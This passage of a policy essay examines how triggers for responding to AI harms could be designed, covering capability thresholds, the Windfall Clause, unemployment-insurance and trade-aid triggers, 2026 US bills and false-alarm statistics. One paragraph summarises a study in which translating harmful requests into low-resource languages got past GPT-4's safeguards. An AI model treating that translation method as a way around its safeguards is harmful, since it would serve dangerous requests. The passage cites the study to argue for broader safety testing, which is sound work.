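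Lists of dangers also differ. The revised framework dropped persuasion as a category, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published three months later, requires companies to assess harmful manipulation along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Abungu and colleagues listed manipulation among their main worries for poorer countries. A company that tests for manipulation in English and French might still miss how well its model can stir up ethnic hatred in Burmese.

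Some evidence suggests that the language of a test matters. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several of these languages, they got past GPT-4's safeguards for 79% of the requests, versus less than 1% in English. GPT-4 is now very old, and newer models may do better. An attacker could also use these translations to harm English speakers, so leaving these languages out of tests can be dangerous for everyone.

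The difficulty of a test also affects whom it protects. Suppose a cyber trigger requires a model to break into a well-defended American bank. Months earlier, the same model might have been able to shut down a provincial hospital in a poor country, where one technician looks after ten-year-old computers. A trigger that came in time to protect the bank would be too late for the hospital. Testing models on weaker systems would give earlier warning, but the rule would then also restrict models that pose little danger to most users.

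Companies make many of these choices themselves. SB 53 requires each large developer to publish the capability thresholds it uses, but lets the developer define them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Government tests are not ready to replace the companies' own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, notes that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Under the proposed framework, a federal centre would develop these methods later, together with the companies whose models it would measure. People in countries with no leading AI company would have little influence over either the thresholds or the methods.

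### The Windfall Clause

A different kind of trigger depends on how much a company gains. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. They measured profit against gross world product, on the reasoning that only a company with transformative AI could capture a substantial share of it. Their illustrative scale worked like income tax bands:

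| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in this band to give away |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Gross world product is now about $120 trillion, so a company would owe nothing on its first $120 billion of profit. On a profit of $2.4 trillion (2% of world output), it would owe about $251 billion, or roughly $30 for every person alive.

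A company can reach the lowest band without transformative AI. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, made about $161 billion in 2022, or 0.16% of world output, because oil was expensive. Under the scale, it would have owed about $600 million. No company has come close to 1%, so reaching the next band would be much stronger evidence of transformative AI.

The scale could also miss a transformation completely. If ten companies each made profits equal to 0.09% of world output, together they would earn more than $1 trillion a year and owe nothing. Fierce competition could keep profits low even as AI displaced millions of workers, with most of the gains going to customers. The clause compares profits with world output but does not track what happens to the world's people. Its great advantage is that payment does not depend on proving that AI caused a particular loss.

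By the end of 2025, no leading AI company had publicly adopted the clause. In 2019, OpenAI set a related rule that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in and left anything above that to its nonprofit parent. OpenAI removed the caps when it restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, instead received about 26% of the company and the right to more shares if their price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. That right depends on what investors think OpenAI is worth, and the share price could rise that much even if the company had helped no one who lost work to its models.

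## How should a trigger be designed when effects are uneven?

A trigger tied to one national figure will often go off too late for the people AI hurts first, while triggers tied to figures for many small groups will sometimes go off by mistake. It therefore makes sense to base cheap responses on group figures and wait for broader evidence before starting expensive ones. Governments have used triggers for economic harm since the 1960s, and most of their mistakes would be easy to repeat with AI.

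### Triggers tied to a place

In the United States, people who lose a job can usually collect unemployment insurance for up to 26 weeks, although some states have shorter limits, such as Florida's 12 weeks when unemployment is low. Since 1970 a programme called Extended Benefits has offered up to 13 more weeks in states with high unemployment. Its main trigger uses the insured unemployment rate, roughly the share of insured workers who are claiming benefits. The rate must average at least 5% over 13 weeks and be at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years.

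States can also adopt a trigger that uses the ordinary unemployment rate, which counts everyone looking for work. Extended Benefits then start when the three-month average reaches 6.5% and is at least 10% higher than in one of the previous two years. If the average reaches 8%, the extension grows to 20 weeks. Only a minority of states have adopted this trigger permanently, partly because they normally pay half the cost.

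The insured rate is a poor guide to who needs help, because many unemployed people don't qualify for benefits or don't claim them. In 2009 it peaked at about 5% nationally, when the ordinary unemployment rate was above 9%. A graduate looking for her first job has no insurance record, so a collapse in graduate hiring would hardly change the insured rate.

The programme originally had a national trigger too, which extended benefits in every state at once. In 1980 it extended them in Michigan, where unemployment was about 12%, and in Wyoming, where it was about 4%. Congress abolished the national trigger in 1981 as part of President Reagan's budget cuts, largely because it spent money in states with plenty of jobs. The same law raised the main state threshold from 4% to 5%. In the recession of 1990–91, only around ten states qualified for Extended Benefits.

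Congress has repeatedly had to pass temporary extensions instead. In 1991 it did so sixteen months after the recession began and eight months after it ended. It took about a year to act in the next recession and about six months in 2008. It acted within weeks only in 2020. Anthropic (2026), in a policy framework published in June, also says that the triggers "can fire late and unevenly".

Comparing unemployment with earlier years also fails when unemployment stays high. If a state's rate rises to 9% and remains there, after two years it is no longer higher than in the earlier years, and the extension ends even though jobs are still scarce. Congress had to relax this rule in December 2010. A permanent fall in demand for some kinds of work would cause the same problem, so a trigger for AI should not assume that high unemployment is temporary.

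### Triggers tied to a cause

A state trigger doesn't help a worker whose occupation is collapsing if most other people in the state still have jobs. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962, assessed groups of workers instead. Workers, their union, their employer or state officials could ask the Department of Labor to investigate whether foreign trade had caused a group's layoffs. If the department certified the group, its members could apply for retraining, money to search for work or move, and up to two and a half years of income support while they trained.

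At first, workers had to show that tariff cuts were the main cause of higher imports and that those imports were the main cause of their layoffs. The government approved no groups of workers until 1969. Congress loosened the test in 1974, and approvals became common. But the law still covered only workers who made "articles", and in the early 2000s the department turned away programmers because it didn't count software sent electronically as an article. The department changed that policy in 2006, after workers challenged it in court.

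Even after certification, well under half of eligible workers usually enrolled. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) found that in places exposed to Chinese imports, federal disability payments rose by more than thirty times as much as payments under Trade Adjustment Assistance. Many people who lost work because of trade evidently got help from a programme with no trade test, or got no help at all.

Evaluations of those who did enrol have produced conflicting results. The research firm Mathematica compared participants with similar people who had claimed only unemployment insurance. In 2012 it reported that participants still earned less four years later, and it estimated the net cost to society at about $54,000 per participant. Benjamin Hyman (2018) compared workers whose cases were assigned, more or less by chance, to stricter or more lenient government investigators. He found that approval raised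 a worker's earnings by a total of about $50,000 over ten years, although the yearly gain had faded by the end. Hyman's method better separates the effect of the aid from differences between workers, and his longer period captures gains that came after training. But his result applies mainly to borderline cases that a stricter investigator would have rejected.

Congress let the programme lapse in July 2022, and the department has been unable to certify new groups since. Workers displaced by AI would have the same problem if their aid depended on a law that Congress had to keep renewing.

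### Triggers tied to a number of layoffs

The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund helps pay for retraining and job-search support after large layoffs in the European Union. A member state can apply when at least 200 people lose their jobs within four months at one company, including its suppliers. It can also combine layoffs at several companies in the same region, with a longer period for small firms in one industry. The threshold was 1,000 when the fund began in 2007 and was later cut to 500, then to 200 in 2021. The cause may be trade, automation or almost any other major restructuring, so nobody has to prove which technology was responsible.

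A threshold set as a fixed number of layoffs disadvantages small countries, so the EU's rules allow exceptions for small labour markets. In 2007 the EU helped 675 textile workers in Malta, far fewer than the threshold at the time but about 0.4% of the country's jobs. The same share in Germany would have been about 170,000 jobs. A threshold set as a share of local employment would need fewer exceptions, though in a very small town the closure of one bakery could meet it.

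The European Court of Auditors found in 2013 that the fund's money took an average of 41 weeks to arrive after an application, so governments had to pay for the help in advance. In 2024 the EU cut the fund's yearly ceiling from €186 million to €30 million, in 2018 prices. Even a prompt trigger is of limited use when the fund has so little money. The fund also responds to layoffs, so it would not help young people if companies stopped hiring them.

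### The proposals of 2026

Several American proposals from 2026 try to prepare for job losses from AI, but they depend on different populations. The most detailed is Senator Ron Wyden's draft bill, published by the Senate Finance Committee as the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026). It would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of regular unemployment benefits. Weekly benefits would replace at least 75% of a worker's earnings, up to a cap, and the federal government would pay for all extensions. The committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) adds that the bill would create an allowance for jobseekers whom ordinary unemployment insurance doesn't cover, including gig workers, and "Transition Wages" for people displaced by AI while they retrain.

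Under Wyden's bill, benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. Blake does not specify whether this is a state's rate or the national one. Under the 2025 bill it builds on, a state would qualify for the basic extension when either its own unemployment rate or the national rate averaged at least 5.5% over three months, or when the national average rose at least half a percentage point above its lowest level of the previous 12 months, according to a summary from the Office of Sen. Bennet (2025). If the new bill keeps this structure, it will bring back the national trigger that Congress abolished in 1981.

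CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes the change as doubling benefits to 52 weeks. But at 8.5% unemployment, existing law already allows up to 46 weeks in states that have adopted the optional trigger. The larger change is that extensions would no longer depend on each state's choices. Blake thought the bill was unlikely to pass because Republicans controlled the Senate. Democrats have since won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027, but the president could still veto it.

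Senator Mark Kelly's bill would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of wages for 26 weeks, as Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reports. Taxes on digital advertising, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI firms would pay for it. Roll Call mentions no unemployment threshold, so insured workers in any state would apparently get the higher benefits even without a national crisis.

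A House bill would instead apply the trigger to a tax rate. It would tax large AI companies to create jobs in areas such as housing and child care, and raise the rate if unemployment rose (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). This would bring in more money when more people needed work, but it would also raise taxes on AI companies during a recession unrelated to AI.

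Anthropic's framework has three tiers, at roughly 5% unemployment, roughly 10%, and levels above historical peaks. For the lowest tier, it proposes training grants and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who take lower-paying jobs. It proposes longer unemployment benefits for the middle tier, and new taxes and possibly a basic income for the highest. The boundary of the highest tier is unclear, because the official monthly unemployment rate peaked at 14.8% in April 2020, while estimates for 1933 are about 25%.

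OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes first making existing programmes work well at scale, then adding automatic cash, training and wage insurance. Part of the plan would be for workers affected by "industry-specific displacement", as quoted in the Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*.

| Proposal | What sets it off | Population measured |
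|---|---|---|
| Wyden's bill | Unemployment of 8.5%, for the longest benefits | A state or the nation, if it follows the 2025 bill |
| Kelly's bill | No threshold reported | None |
| Casar's bill | A rise in unemployment, for higher taxes | Apparently the nation |
| Anthropic's framework | Unemployment of about 5%, about 10% or above past peaks | The nation |
| OpenAI's safety nets | Displacement, partly by industry | Partly workers in one industry |

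A national unemployment threshold could leave out a very large group. Manning and Aguirre rated 6.1 million Americans, mostly clerical workers, as most vulnerable to AI. If they all lost their jobs and kept looking for work, unemployment would rise from 4.0% to about 7.6%. That would be a catastrophe for them, but the rate would still be below thresholds of 8.5% and 10%, though above the 5.5% threshold in the 2025 bill.

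Anthropic acknowledges that people may keep their jobs while their pay and security get worse, and it recommends watching wages and underemployment too. Yet it puts targeted help for hard-hit industries in the 10% tier, along with payments for people who cannot find a first job. These measures are the best suited to uneven effects, and there is no obvious reason to delay them until a tenth of the national workforce is unemployed.

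### Does aid need to depend on AI being the cause?

Two clerks in the same town might lose identical jobs in the same week, one to an AI system and the other to a merger. Both would face the same rent and the same few vacancies, so giving only one of them two years of support would be hard to justify. The Searchlight Institute compares OpenAI's proposal to the restrictive rules of Trade Adjustment Assistance and warns Congress against limits that would keep workers from benefits. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* likewise recommends protecting people who lose a job "for any reason".

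Proof would also be very hard to get. Economists with payroll records for millions of workers still disagree about how much AI has reduced hiring. An individual applicant would have to show why a manager cut a particular job or never advertised it.

The best argument for a cause test is that it limits spending. US employers attribute only about one layoff in 300 to AI. Long retraining for everyone they lay off would be extremely expensive and often pointless, since many people soon find similar work. But a programme can also control costs by basing support on a worker's job prospects. A welder whose plant is closed for two months needs temporary income. Whatever the cause of the layoff, a records clerk in a town where nobody is hiring clerks may need a new occupation.

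Responsibility matters more when deciding who should pay. Taxes on AI companies' revenue can fund help without linking each job loss to a particular model. Casar's bill works this way, with one exception. A company that runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. The government would then have to find out why the company employed fewer people.

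Even without the cause test, unemployment insurance would not be enough by itself. Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that sweeping job losses would require other responses. Insurance replaces part of a lost wage for a limited time, so it cannot do much for someone whose occupation has no future.

### Delay

Averaging over several months makes a trigger more reliable but slower. Suppose unemployment jumps from 4% to 7% in January and stays there. The three-month average is 5% in January, 6% in February and 7% in March. The average passes a 6.5% threshold in March, but officials don't find out until April, when the March figures appear. With a 5.5% threshold, they would find out one month earlier.

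A slow change can fail to set off a trigger based on speed. If AI raised unemployment by 0.4 points a year, the rate would go from 4% to 6% in five years without ever rising half a point within 12 months. A threshold of 5.5% would catch this, but only after nearly four years. Using both a level and a rate of change, as the 2025 bill does, covers fast and slow changes better than using either alone.

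Triggers based on speed can also give false alarms. The half-point rule closely resembles one that the economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 for sending automatic payments early in a recession. Unemployment met Sahm's threshold in July 2024, but no recession followed, partly because more people looking for work had pushed unemployment up.

The data can also disappear. A government shutdown left the United States without an unemployment rate for October 2025. That year the payroll company ADP also stopped giving the Federal Reserve some of its employment data. Any law with an automatic trigger should specify a substitute source and what happens when a figure is missing. It should also fund better official data. *Kelly, Banks, Young Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track, Inform AI’s Impact*, from the Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, describes a bill to modernise federal labour surveys, which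 would make group triggers less dependent on data from private companies.

### Gaming

Companies have reasons to describe the same layoffs differently to different audiences. An executive might credit AI when talking to investors, because it makes the company sound efficient, but blame the economy when talking to a government that taxes automation. In March 2025 New York added a box to its layoff notices for employers to tick if automation was a reason, and for most of the following year no company ticked it.

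Philippine labour law creates a similar temptation. An employer who dismisses people because of labour-saving equipment or redundancy owes them at least a month's pay for each year of service. An employer who cuts jobs to prevent losses generally owes half as much. A call centre that replaced staff with AI would therefore save money by claiming it cut the jobs to prevent losses, and official records could understate automation.

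Subsidies can be abused as well. Anthropic suggests tax credits for firms that move workers into new roles when they adopt AI, but warns that the credits could invite fraud and prop up weak firms. A company could also collect the credit for people it never planned to dismiss. Triggers based on records collected for another purpose, such as payroll taxes, are harder to manipulate than triggers based on the reasons companies give.

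### A hundred groups and five false alarms

Watching many groups separately creates a statistical problem. Suppose a government tracks 100 groups, such as young programmers or clerks in one region, and each has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm when nothing unusual is happening. The expected number of false alarms is 100 × 0.05, or five per round of checks. If the groups are independent, the chance of at least one is

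1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.994

so a false alarm somewhere is almost certain. With checks every three months, the government should expect about twenty a year. Real groups are not fully independent, since a slowdown affects many at once. False alarms would then tend to come in clusters, but the expected number would still be five per round.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real harm. Suppose AI reduces one group's employment by 2.5 times the standard error, the typical size of random errors in that group's figure. The table compares three rules, assuming normally distributed errors and independent readings.

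| Rule | Expected false alarms | Chance of at least one | Chance of detecting the real fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading, 5% false-alarm rate | 5 | 99.4% | 80% |
| Two readings in a row, 5% each | 0.25 | 22% | 65% |
| One reading, 0.05% false-alarm rate | 0.05 | 5% | 21% |

The strictest rule almost eliminates false alarms, but it misses nearly four out of five real falls of this size. Waiting for a second reading is a better compromise, though it adds three months' delay. Better data would reduce both kinds of error. Quadrupling a survey's sample size halves the standard error, so the same fall would be five times the standard error and even the strictest rule would detect it about 96% of the time.

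How many false alarms a government can accept depends on what it does in response to an alarm. Five false alarms cost $5 million if each starts a $1 million inquiry, but even one could be very expensive if it starts a national tax increase.

### Matching the evidence to the response

A tiered design uses this difference in cost. Group data trigger an inquiry and, if the harm looks real, targeted aid. National data trigger larger fiscal measures, and evidence of worldwide effects or of AI capabilities triggers international action.

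| Evidence | Examples | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Hiring, employment and pay by occupation, age and place | Inquiry, then retraining and income support |
| National | Unemployment, median income, labour's share of income | Longer benefits, aid to states, new taxes |
| Worldwide or capability | Growth in gross world product, results of dangerous-capability tests | Joint testing, limits on dangerous models, aid between countries |

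Suppose AI has harmed ten of the 100 groups, and the first rule in the table detects eight of them. The other 90 produce an average of 4.5 false alarms, so about a third of all alarms are wrong. Investigators could check each alarm against job advertisements, tax records and interviews with workers. If they dismissed most of the false alarms, aid would go mainly to groups that needed it. They should have a short deadline, after which aid would start provisionally, so that an underfunded agency couldn't delay help by not finishing its work.

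The group tier has to track hiring and pay as well as job losses. Hiring figures would show when graduates never get a first job, and pay figures would show cases like the handloom weavers, whose numbers grew while their earnings collapsed. Officials should fix the list of groups in advance but review it regularly. A minimum group size would keep the number of inquiries manageable, but it should be relative to the local labour market. Otherwise small places would need exceptions, as Malta's textile workers did.

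Alarms from many groups at once can also be evidence of a national change. If there were no real change and the groups were independent, twelve or more of the 100 alarms would go off together less than once in 200 rounds. An ordinary recession could also cause such a cluster. Triggering extended benefits in that case would not be a serious mistake, since they are meant for recessions anyway. A permanent tax on AI would need better evidence of a lasting shift, such as several years in which output grew while labour's share of income fell.

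The worldwide tier would be the hardest to build. Figures for gross world product are annual and appear months late, so governments could use them to justify sharing the gains from a boom but not to spot a dangerous model in time. They would need capability tests for that, and would then have to decide quickly. The US government took three days to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026, but no international body has comparable authority. Governments could agree in advance which test results would require a joint response, although powerful countries might ignore the agreement when it became inconvenient.

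The tiers also need to operate independently. Making targeted aid wait for national unemployment to rise would repeat the weakness in Anthropic's framework, and if international action had to wait for widespread job losses, it could come after people had lost control of a dangerous system. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the pace of AI job loss is no excuse for failing to help workers today. Better unemployment insurance would be useful under nearly any forecast, so it needs no AI trigger.

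### Harms the tiers would still miss

The group tier depends on records that many countries do not have. Adding informal workers, such as the tailor with her notebook, to the list of groups would not help unless somebody regularly measured their incomes.

In 2016, African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency that insures governments against drought, initially concluded that it owed Malawi no payment, although millions of people there were short of food. The agency had estimated crop losses by running rainfall data through a computer model, which was set up for a slower-growing variety of maize than most farmers had planted. After a review it paid about $8 million, but the money arrived months after the government had declared an emergency. An automatic trigger for AI could fail in a similar way if its designers misunderstood how people in a country earned their living.

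Some countries could detect the harm but not afford a large response. Anthropic notes that only 52% of the world's people have any social protection. The Philippines has unemployment insurance, but it pays half of a worker's insured salary for at most two months. If foreign companies replaced Filipino call-centre workers with AI, the Philippine government would receive the unemployment claims while most of the savings went abroad. Those job losses would not set off any American trigger.

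An international fund could help if countries could apply for money after a sudden loss of export work, much as EU members apply to the European fund. The fund would need reliable contributions before the losses occurred. A levy on AI companies' worldwide revenue could provide the money, but the countries where those companies are based would have to agree to send part of the proceeds abroad.

A country with weak statistics can still respond quickly. In 2020, Togo, one of the world's poorest countries, sent emergency cash to informal workers through their mobile phones. It later used phone records and satellite images to estimate who was poorest. People without phones were much harder to reach, and the later payments relied on foreign donors.
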